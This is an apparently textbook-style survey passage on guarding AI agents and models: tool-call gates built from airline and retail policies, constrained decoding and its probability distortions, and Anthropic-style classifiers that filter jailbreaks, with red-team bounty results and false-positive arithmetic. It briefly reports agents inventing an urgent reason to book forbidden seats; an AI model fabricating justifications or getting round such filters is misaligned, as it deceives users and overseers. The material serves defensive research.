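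The gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs, and 750 new runs on the same tasks showed almost the same gain. The share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8 to 26 per cent. A forbidden cancellation can't be undone, and the benchmark scores the final state of the database, so an agent that makes one has already failed. If a gate blocks the call, the agent can still succeed and learns that something is wrong. The gains came mostly from the 26 tasks where a gate intervened. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent, while the change on the others could have been due to chance.

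The error messages may account for part of the gain, and Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well. The gates didn't help on the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent on the airline tasks, but the experiment wasn't repeated.

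The four gates also varied widely in effectiveness. The gate that checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and accounted for most of the improvement. The baggage allowance gate blocked 42 calls, only 2 of them correctly.

### When the agent gets stuck

In one of the airline tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. Sah and Sah found this kind of failure on a larger scale. Their enforcement layer stopped up to 94 per cent of non-compliant actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks without a violation. After a block, agents recovered at most 21 per cent of the time, and almost never in complex retail tasks.

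A gate that enforces safety properties always leaves the agent a permitted action, because doing nothing breaks no such rule. In this respect, shielding tool calls is easier than shielding a moving car. But the agent can finish its task only if a permitted route exists and the agent finds it. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that has to combine database tables and begins before it has fully checked its access rights. Blocking the unsafe query leaves the job undone. When the gate also offered trusted guidance, the agent completed the check and used a restricted, read-only view of the data. The benefit of such guidance varied considerably between models.

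Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built a shield that tracks what the agent still has to do and suggests a next step. A language model first translates a company's manual into temporal logic, the notation used for the water tank's shield. The refund policy would become two formulas:

G(refund → O verified)

F(refunded ∨ declined)

G again means "at every step", while O means "now or earlier" and F means "at some point before the session ends". The first formula is a prohibition and the second is a duty. As with the tank, software turns the formulas into a game and marks the moves that would lead to a violation. It also marks the tools that would bring an unmet duty closer to completion. A separate solver checks the arguments of the tool calls.

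In one test task, a user asks for a business-class seat on a short flight, but the manual allows this only for urgent reasons. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason. A gate that only blocks the booking can leave the user with no flight. MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the same call with economy class. This is close to a projection, since the suggested call is permitted and differs from the agent's own in one argument, but the agent still decides whether to make it.

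MENTOR handles duties by blocking the agent from ending the session while a duty is open. As the theory predicts, this can't force the agent to act. In one set of tests, the shield stopped blocking after 25 calls so that a stuck agent could finish.

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and measured the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs. For GPT-5.4 mini, the shield raised that share from 34 to 61 per cent on airline tasks and from 21 to 40 per cent on retail tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks, it made little difference, 26 per cent against 23. Weak models gained the most. On banking tasks, Llama 3.1 went from 0 to 76 per cent, while the stronger Qwen3.6 went from 82 to 90. Another guard, which used a language model to judge calls, once blocked 50 in a row, including harmless lookups, because it misinterpreted a rule about asking for confirmation.

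*PolicyGuide* (2026) also turns policies into workflows and tracks several open requests at once. It reports an average gain of 20 points in the share of tasks that succeed on all four attempts. MENTOR checks only tool calls, not what the agent writes to people, so Anand and colleagues consider it unsuitable for agents that have to talk to customers. In the refund example, MENTOR could require the identity lookup but couldn't check how the agent asked for Maria's details.

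### Gates for systems already in violation

Most gates are designed for systems that start in a permitted state. In *SiLR*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider agents that must repair a system already breaking its limits, such as a power grid with several overloaded lines. If the repair takes three steps, the grid is still in violation after the first two. A gate that only permits calls leading to a fully safe state would therefore block the first step.

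SiLR first runs each proposed call on a simulated copy of the power grid. It allows the call only if it overloads no additional lines and makes no existing overload more than about 5 per cent worse. A rule that allowed any call that didn't increase the total overload could let one line get much worse. For example, if two lines have overloads of 10 each and a call would change them to 19 and 0.1, the total would fall from 20 to 19.1, but one line would be much closer to failure.

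Zhou and colleagues prove that no single score can replace this comparison. Suppose line A has an overload of 2 in one state, and lines A and B each have an overload of 0.9 in another. SiLR rejects a move from the first state to the second because it overloads B, and rejects the reverse move because it increases the overload on A. But any score is either equal for the two states or lower for one of them, so a gate that allows every move that doesn't raise the score will allow at least one of these moves.

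In three scenarios with seven runs each, agents with SiLR repaired the grid in all 21 runs. They repaired it in 9 with the best total-score gate and in none with the gate that demanded full safety at every step. The advantage was smaller on the full set of 24 scenarios, where agents with SiLR repaired the grid in all 120 runs, compared with 96. With a simpler gate that only rejects actions that overload new lines, they repaired it in 113, but that gate let through 11 of 120 attacks designed to concentrate the load on one line, while SiLR stopped all of them.

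The 5 per cent tolerance can accumulate, so an overload could in principle grow by almost half over the eight steps of an episode. The method also needs an accurate simulator, which grid operators have but a customer-service department does not.

### Translating written policy into checkable rules

When a person writes a gate by hand, translating the policy into code is slow, but the translation can be inspected. Several newer systems have a language model do the translation, and Yu and colleagues counted the errors. Their model turned an instruction to "authenticate the user" at the start of the conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have proceeded. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could even look up a flight's status.

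The model extracted 79 candidate rules from the airline policy and 53 from the retail policy. A structural defect of this kind affected 37 per cent of the airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail rules. Simple checks against the list of tools and their arguments caught these defects. When the team switched off all the checks in a separate test, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

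These checks can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. From "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request", the model produced a rule against sending a request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The team found the error by replaying recorded conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs. A less frequent error remained in the finished gate, which refused cabin changes on basic-economy flights. The airline's policy forbids modifying these flights but allows a change of cabin. The hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it.

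With the checked rules in place, the share of database changes that broke the encoded policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent on airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent on retail tasks. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes. Because a gate could look good just by reducing the number of changes, Yu and colleagues also counted the runs that succeeded without any violation. The share of such runs rose from 32.4 to 47.6 per cent on airline tasks, far above the figures of Sah and Sah, though the two studies used different agents and gates. More than half of the remaining retail violations fell under two clauses that the model had never turned into rules, and a gate gives no warning when a rule is missing.

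*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a translation by turning a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then using a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. A mismatch reveals an error, but a model that misreads the rule the same way each time will pass. MENTOR's translation loop instead tests with invented examples of compliant and non-compliant behaviour. How well this works depends heavily on the translating model. In one domain, the same agent succeeded on all three attempts at 64 per cent of tasks when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, and at 34 per cent when Claude Sonnet did.

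Sometimes the policy has no single correct translation. The airline requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking. If a customer says yes to a list of three changes, that could count as one confirmation or as three. Yu and colleagues scored the same recordings of the ungated agent both ways. The agent broke the policy in 66.3 per cent of its changes if each change needed its own yes, and in 36.8 per cent if one yes could cover a whole list.

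## How does constrained decoding change what a language model writes?

Constrained decoding rules out individual tokens while the model is still writing, whereas a gate checks a tool call after the agent has written it. Developers mostly use constrained decoding when another program will read the output, because a single missing bracket can make that program fail. Open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar work this way, and so does OpenAI's API, as Dang, Song and colleagues note in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026).

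Under constrained decoding, the software draws one of the tokens the constraint allows, and the model has to continue from there, even if it gave that token almost no probability. The model gets no error message, unlike an agent whose call a gate has blocked.

### Masking one token at a time

Suppose a program expects a short text in the JSON format, such as `{"x": 12}`, where the number can be any whole number. The developer describes the permitted texts with a grammar, a set of rules for building them out of symbols. For simple formats, software turns the grammar into a finite automaton, like the one behind the water tank's shield. Nested formats such as program code need a parser, which also keeps a stack of everything that is still open. Each token then takes four steps:

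1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The automaton or parser marks each token after which some permitted text is still reachable.
3. The software sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking, and divides the rest by their sum.
4. It draws a token, updates the state of the automaton or parser, and starts again. It can stop only when the text is complete.

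After `{"x": 1`, for example, the next token can be another digit or the closing brace, but not a letter.

The second step looks ahead as a least-restrictive shield does, but usually without a deadline. Dang and colleagues point out that the standard tools accept a token if the text could still be completed validly, however long that takes. A model can therefore keep opening brackets until it reaches its length limit, which leaves the output invalid. Their method works backwards from the limit, marking the automaton's states from which the text can be finished in one more token, then in two, and so on. It then masks any token that leaves too little room to finish.

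### Tokens and grammar symbols

A grammar's symbols are units such as keywords, numbers and brackets. A model's tokens are common strings of characters, so a token may contain several symbols or only part of one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the formula `(bvand s t)`, which a model might begin with the tokens `(`, `b` and `v`. The parser cannot advance past the bracket until the operator is complete. But the lexer, a separate component that groups characters into symbols, has already narrowed the operator to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`. The next token can therefore be `a`, `l` or `o`, but not `x`.

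Handling this mismatch poorly can make the output worse. Suppose the vocabulary has a single token for `{"`, which the model almost always uses to open an object. If the software accepts only tokens that match exactly one grammar symbol, the model has to write the brace and the quotation mark separately, a split it has rarely seen in training. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that misaligned tokens can significantly lower accuracy and proposed enforcing the grammar with as few interventions as possible.

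Checking a whole vocabulary at every step also takes time. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) reduces this time by computing in advance which sequences of symbols a single token can produce. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) proves that a finite automaton can recognise all the parser stacks that accept a given token, so the software can look up a precomputed mask. With this method, generating Java, Go, Python or JSON is almost as fast as generating unconstrained text. The slowdown is therefore now a smaller problem than the way masking changes the model's probabilities.

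### Why masking is not the projection

The nearest permitted distribution over whole texts is the model's own distribution conditioned on the text being permitted. Masking produces a different distribution, as Özgü and colleagues show with strings of five binary digits, an example adapted from earlier work by Park and colleagues. A string that starts with 1 can continue in any way, but one that starts with 0 can contain only 0s. This leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the 16 that start with 1.

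Suppose the model gives all 32 possible strings the same probability. Conditioning keeps the 17 valid strings equally likely, so 00000 has a probability of 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Under masking, both digits are allowed at the first step, and the model picks 0 half of the time. Every later digit must then be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2, and the other 16 valid strings have 1/32 each. The KL divergence from the original distribution is 1.39 for masking and 0.63 for conditioning.

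The error comes from rescaling. Let *m* be the total probability of the allowed tokens at some step. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by *m*, so the probability of a complete text becomes

*p*(text) / (*m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ).

A text's probability rises most when the mask removes the most probability along the way. For 00000, *m* is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so its probability rises sixteenfold, from 1/32 to 1/2. For the strings that start with 1, *m* is always 1, so their probabilities don't change.

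To get the conditioned distribution, the software would have to weigh each token by what is likely to follow it. Let Φ(*y*) be the probability that the text ends up permitted if the model writes token *y* next and then continues without any constraint. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of *y* is

*p*(*y*) Φ(*y*) / Σ *p*(*y*′) Φ(*y*′),

where the sum runs over the allowed tokens. In the example, Φ is 1 for a leading 1 and 1/16 for a leading 0, because four more 0s have to follow by chance. The weights are 1/2 and 1/32, which gives the leading 0 its correct probability of 1/17.

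In *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) observe that masking amounts to setting Φ to 1 for every allowed token. They prove that a masked step is exact only if Φ is the same for all allowed tokens. They also measure the error in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. When Qwen3-8B wrote in small JSON formats that allowed between 3 and 24 texts, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. For strings of balanced brackets it reached 0.996, an extreme case because the model had only about one chance in ten million of writing a valid string unaided.

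The distortion can also change which answer is most likely. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model to complete a line of code that calculates the rank of a matrix. The model gave 57 per cent of its probability to `matrix_rank`, a function the installed version of the library no longer has. The replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, had 19 per cent, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, had 0.2 per cent. With masking, `matrix_power` became the most likely answer at 58 per cent. The mask allowed the token `matrix` because some valid functions start with it. Once the model had written `matrix_`, the mask removed `rank`, which had over 99 per cent of the probability, and most of the remaining probability was on `power`.

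### Repairs and their costs

Calculating Φ would solve the problem, but Nie and colleagues prove that this is #P-hard for general grammars, which makes it at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate Φ or avoid needing it.

Rejection sampling, which discards invalid texts and draws again, doesn't need Φ, but valid texts are often rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write test scripts for the database program SQLite, and only 2 of 500 drafts fitted the grammar. Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) show in *Approximately Aligned Decoding* that the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text. If every token has a 1 per cent chance of introducing an error, a valid text of 200 tokens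 takes about 7 attempts on average, and one of 1,000 tokens takes about 23,000.

Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024. Their algorithm, ASAp, initially sets its estimate of Φ to 1 wherever it has no evidence to the contrary. When a draft reaches a dead end, ASAp subtracts the lost probability from its estimate for every prefix that led there, so later drafts go that way less often. The estimates eventually become exact, but this can take thousands of samples. In the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the conditioned distribution than samples from plain masking.

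Melcer and colleagues reduce the computation needed by keeping most of a failed draft instead of starting again, but this introduces some distortion. In one test they used three-letter strings made of A, B and C, and forbade every string starting with A except AAC. The KL divergence from the ideal distribution was 0.38 for masking, 0.15 for their method and 0.001 for ASAp. When they allowed only two strings, ASAp ran the model 5.7 times per token of output, while their method ran it 2.7 times.

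Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which improves a valid text through random changes. The algorithm starts with a masked sample *w*, cuts it off at some point and writes a new ending under the mask. It accepts the new text *w*′ with probability

min{ 1, [*p*(*w*′) × *q*(*w* | *w*′)] / [*p*(*w*) × *q*(*w*′ | *w*)] },

where *q*(*w*′ | *w*) is the probability of proposing *w*′ from *w*. The total probability of all valid texts would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and nobody has to compute it.

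In the binary example, suppose the algorithm always rewrites the whole string. Masking proposes 00000 sixteen times as often as any other valid string, although the model assigns them equal probability. The algorithm therefore always accepts a move away from 00000 and accepts a proposed move to it one time in sixteen. One step lowers the probability of 00000 from 50 to 27 per cent, and five steps lower it to 7 per cent, close to the correct value of 6 per cent.

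On logic and parsing tasks, ten such steps reduced the KL divergence by a factor of 2 to 5 compared with masking, depending on how the algorithm chose where to cut. Each sample then takes up to eleven rounds of generation instead of one. The team also used the samples as starting inputs for an automated search for software bugs. After an hour, the best version had covered 33.7 per cent of SQLite's code branches, compared with 28.3 per cent for masking. However, the variants that came closest to the conditioned distribution covered slightly less code than the others, so a smaller divergence did not always mean more useful text.

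Sequential Monte Carlo instead generates several texts in parallel. At each step it multiplies each text's weight by *m*, the share of probability that the mask kept, then copies high-weight texts and drops low-weight ones. A binary string that starts with 0 loses half its weight at every later step, which offsets the distortion. Dang and colleagues improve the method by training a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model and estimate which tokens are likely to lead to valid endings. The method then needs far fewer parallel texts, but the constraint has to be simple enough for a finite automaton to check.

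#### Going back

Li and colleagues' algorithm can delete what it has written. When the mask removes `rank` in the matrix example, the algorithm recalculates how likely the first token, `matrix`, should have been. Its probability falls from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent, so the algorithm keeps the token with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9 per cent. Otherwise it goes back and chooses a different beginning, which usually leads to `linalg.matrix_rank`.

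The same rule corrects the binary example exactly. A string that starts with 0 survives the next four steps with probabilities of 2/3, 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17, which reduce its overall probability from 1/2 to 1/17. In general, the method is exact only relative to what it has explored, because it assumes that every unexplored continuation is valid.

Li and colleagues compared masking with backtracking on 419 functions from the software library TensorFlow whose names became longer in version 2. When only names valid in version 2 were allowed, the coding model Qwen2.5 Coder 7B completed 18 per cent of the calls correctly with masking and 55 per cent with backtracking, compared with 7 per cent without a constraint. On 1,000 files of real code from GitHub, the figures were 36 per cent with masking and 49 per cent with backtracking. Backtracking ran the model about 20 per cent more often than masking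 when the short names were valid, and about 60 per cent more often when the long names were required.

#### Reusing the parser

Özgü and colleagues estimate Φ from information that masking software already has. Their method, SHIM, draws 1,000 texts from the unconstrained model and runs them through the parser. It records the parser's state, the lexer's state and the token at each step, and whether the finished text was valid. It then takes at most five minutes to fit a small model that predicts validity from the recorded states and tokens. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction and rescales the results. The mask stays in place, so every finished text still fits the grammar.

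They tested SHIM with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for logical formulas. The simplest version that used all this information, a logistic regression, matched or beat masking on 12 of them, and its average KL divergence was about a quarter of masking's. It took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. It was faster than masking probably because it avoided beginnings that force a long ending. The comparison with ASAp may understate its performance, because the team stopped it at 100 samples per grammar. On four database queries, SHIM's results were mixed, and masking was best on the only query that joined two tables. SHIM needs new training samples for each grammar and each language model.

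### Training the model through the mask

These repairs all leave the language model unchanged. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model so that its most probable answers fit the grammar better. For each input, the model samples three answers at random under the mask. Beam search, which develops several drafts in parallel and keeps the most probable, supplies a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores all four, and reinforcement learning makes the answers that score above the others more likely.

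The training needs no correct answers because the frozen model can calculate both parts of the score by itself. The direct reward is the average log-probability of the answer given the input, and the reverse reward is the average log-probability of the input given the answer. The model calculates both without the mask, because rescaling the masked probabilities can make a valid text look likely even if each of its tokens had a low probability before masking.

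The team tested Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: translating English into written labels for signs, classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text. The trained models used greedy decoding, always taking the most probable allowed token. They scored 9.8 points higher on average than the untrained models under the same mask. The largest gain was in the smallest model's translation score, which rose from 34.2 to 57.0 on a 100-point scale that measures overlap with a reference translation.

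Either reward alone could lead the model to take a shortcut. The direct reward favoured generic answers that left out information from the input, while the reverse reward favoured certain tokens that fitted the grammar but added nothing useful. With only the reverse reward, the largest model's score for finding names fell from 75.2 to 59.7. Training with both rewards beat the untrained model with greedy decoding in all nine settings, though it sometimes did worse than training with a single reward. The model would need to be trained again for a new grammar.

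Tuccio and colleagues also compared the smallest model with methods that draw ten samples and correct for the mask. Importance sampling, one of these methods, scored 30.2 on translation, below both plain greedy masking at 33.9 and the trained model at 55.4. But it did best on the abstracts, scoring 44.2 against 40.0 for the trained model. Correcting the distribution restores the model's original relative probabilities for valid answers, and a weak model may assign high probability to poor ones.

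### When the constraint excludes good answers

The repairs also depend on the constraint permitting the right texts. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the programs a model is likely to write, the programs the constraint allows, and the valid programs the task calls for. The paper uses "alignment" to mean the overlap of these three sets, a narrower meaning than the usual one in AI safety.

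Researchers tested a constraint that checks the syntax and types of TypeScript programs as a model writes them. The six models they tested solved more programming problems without the constraint in almost every setting. Qwen-2.5 32B, for instance, solved 82 per cent of one set of problems without it and 72 per cent with it. The constraint doesn't support every feature of TypeScript, and it rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs that Gemma-2 2B had written without it and that the ordinary compiler accepted.

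In one of these programs, the model calls a function named `isPalindrome` and defines it further down, which TypeScript allows. But the constraint accepts only functions that the program has already defined, so it steers the model to `isNaN` after the letters `is`. `isNaN` is a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The finished program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

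Correcting the distribution can't solve this problem, because the conditioned distribution also gives the excluded programs zero probability. Li and colleagues saw this when they tried backtracking with a similar type constraint. On one set of problems, StarCoder2 7B solved 52 per cent with masking and 54 per cent with backtracking, but 57 per cent with no constraint.

Biagiola and colleagues still advise developers to choose a constraint that is too narrow over one that is too wide, because everything the narrow one lets through is valid. Designers of physical shields make the same choice when they draw a simple shape inside the true safe region. The developer can then widen the constraint or train the model to fit it. When the team rewarded Qwen-2.5 for writing programs that the constraint allows, the model's score under the constraint rose from 72 to 78 per cent, still below the 82 per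 cent it reached without the constraint.

The results were better when the constraint covered the whole language. The team wrote a complete grammar for TOML, a format for configuration files, and measured how often the output matched a reference exactly. Gemma-2 2B improved from 31 to 48 per cent. Qwen-2.5 32B gained one percentage point, and a newer model with 80 billion parameters gained nothing, because it rarely made syntax errors even without the constraint.

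Then they removed one optional feature from the grammar, the space before an equals sign. `x= 1` and `x = 1` mean the same thing in TOML, so the narrower grammar could still express every document. But the largest model fell from 62.5 to 1.9 per cent, mostly because it failed to finish in time. Removing the space barely affected Qwen-2.5 32B, and banning comments made no difference. A developer could not have predicted from the grammar alone which restriction would harm performance.

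### Form and meaning

Even a complete grammar covers only part of what makes a text correct. Without a constraint, Qwen-2.5 32B made errors in 102 of 1,000 TOML documents. In 66 of those 102, it defined the same key in conflicting ways. The grammar can't rule out this error, because each line is well formed by itself.

A model can also satisfy a rule while defeating its purpose. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to summarise the history of artificial intelligence without the letter A, and masked every token that contained it. The result included "investiging computionl modeles" and Cyrillic letters that look like A. Their own method produced ordinary sentences that avoided the letter, so some of the damage came from the masking rather than the rule. Like the water tank's shield, a grammar enforces only what someone wrote into it, so it can guarantee that a medical answer contains a dose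 in milligrams without guaranteeing that the dose is safe.

For alignment, constrained decoding is therefore most useful when a text's form determines its effect. If the grammar for an agent's email tool lists the approved addresses, the agent can't use that tool to write to anyone else, whatever its training or instructions. The grammar places no comparable limit on what the agent says in the message. A constraint serves the aims of whoever writes it, so it makes a system safer only if those aims are acceptable.

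## How do output filters work, and what limits them?

An output filter is meant to assess a text's meaning, while a grammar checks only its form. The filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that estimates how likely the prompt, the answer or both are to contain forbidden material. If the estimate is too high, the system blocks the exchange or sends it elsewhere. AI companies use these filters mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

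### From written rules to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters. The developers start with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. (This is a different document from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.) A constitution about chemical weapons permits explanations of household chemicals and school chemistry, but forbids help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the filter would block far more harmless questions.

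The developers then turn these rules into training data:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new jailbreak attempts.
3. The developers add a large pool of harmless requests from contractors.
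4. They fine-tune one language model to classify prompts and another to classify answers.

Because the rules are plain text, developers can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to read an answer as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores after four successive sentences are 0.01, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.7. The system stops at the fourth sentence, but the user has already read the first three. It also can't take back the stop if a fifth sentence would have lowered the score. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the classifier partly on its highest score so far:

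*p* = (1 − ω) × (current score) + ω × (highest score so far).

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, because training on the highest score alone can be unstable.

When a score passes the threshold, the system uses a fallback, such as ending the answer with a refusal or, as with Claude Fable 5, sending the request to a weaker model. This step can fail even if the classifier is right. During one test, a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic did not apply these filters to its contractors' exchanges for 11 months.

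### Why thresholds are hard to set

A lower threshold for flagging catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, false positives can outnumber correct flags even when the false positive rate is tiny.

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. A million requests include 100 harmful ones, of which the filter flags 95. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 1,095 flagged requests, or 8.7 per cent, are harmful. In general, the harmful share of flagged requests is

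π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*),

where π is the share of all requests that are harmful, *c* is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and *f* is its false positive rate.

Catching every harmful request would raise the share of flags that are correct only to 9.1 per cent, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent. This share also depends heavily on π, the proportion of requests that are harmful. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, 91 per cent of the original filter's flags would be correct. A filter can look accurate in a test with many harmful requests and still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use, so developers can't treat a single flag as proof that a user meant harm.

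Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that blocked the most jailbreaks while false positives stayed within fixed limits. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the limits were 5 per cent for single questions and an increase of 0.5 percentage points for longer conversations. Developers may also revise such choices after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives.

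### Anthropic's 2025 system

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype and an improved version. The prototype, designed mainly for robustness, would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak for it, with rewards of up to $15,000. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a field. The participants were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submitted method got answers to all ten, even though an answer needed only half the detail an unprotected model would give to count.

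The improved version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95 per cent of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model's safety training alone. It needed 23.7 per cent more compute than the unguarded model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, notes that this increase was not statistically significant.

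The refusal rate is low partly because the subject is narrow. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74 per cent. Even the narrow version had a more noticeable effect on people who asked about chemistry.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a version focused on chemical weapons. In seven days, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did by the end, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Some conditions favoured the attackers. An automatic grader gave them immediate feedback, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the test, though it could in real use.

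A filter that sometimes fails may still be useful if an attacker needs many answers. Suppose a process has ten steps and the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer about each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar calculation, based on their most successful participant, to argue that the prototype could greatly reduce the help available to non-experts. They call the calculation illustrative because it assumes the steps are independent and equally difficult. An attacker who can retry a question, or look up a missing step elsewhere, would do better.

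### The 2026 successor

Some answers look harmless until they are read with the prompt. The older output classifier received only the answer, so in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier that evaluates the prompt and answer together. Testers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often, but the exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more compute than the older pair.

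The team reduced this overhead with a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The first classifier can have a low threshold because a flag leads to another check instead of a refusal.

A second filter can remove most of the false alarms in the base-rate example. About 1 in 12 of the requests flagged by the first filter is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all requests. If the second filter checks these flagged requests and catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it flags about 90 harmful and 10 harmless requests. Nine out of ten final flags are correct, but the system misses 10 harmful requests instead of 5. The second filter would wrongly flag more than 1 per cent if both filters tended to make the same mistakes, so it helps if they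 work differently.

In the final system, the low-compute classifier is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the model already produces. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, a probe on every layer would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

Training a probe to score each token is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with the same words as a harmless one, and ordinary training would push the probe's estimate for those words towards 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues average the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one unusual token doesn't trigger a flag. They then weight each position in proportion to exp(averaged score). With only two positions, scoring −4 and 2, the second would get 99.8 per cent of the weight. This weighting lets the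 probe rate a harmless opening as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful.

On recorded jailbreak attempts, the best probe performed almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the classifier's than two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone. The production system escalates about 5.5 per cent of traffic and calculates the final score as 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

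Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of requests. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1 per cent to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The team also compared it with the earlier designs. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

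| System | Filter compute (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

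The reduction in compute is the clearest improvement. Anthropic also reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from the 2025 figure of 0.38 percentage points to 0.05 per cent. But when the team rebuilt the older design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of requests, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. Most of the remaining flags may still be false alarms. If 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the flagged requests could be harmful.

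The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found only one vulnerability in the production system. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its rate therefore extends to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is above the older design's rate. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the production system, but experts working outside the reward programme found some for the cascade without a probe, after substantial effort and with automated tools.

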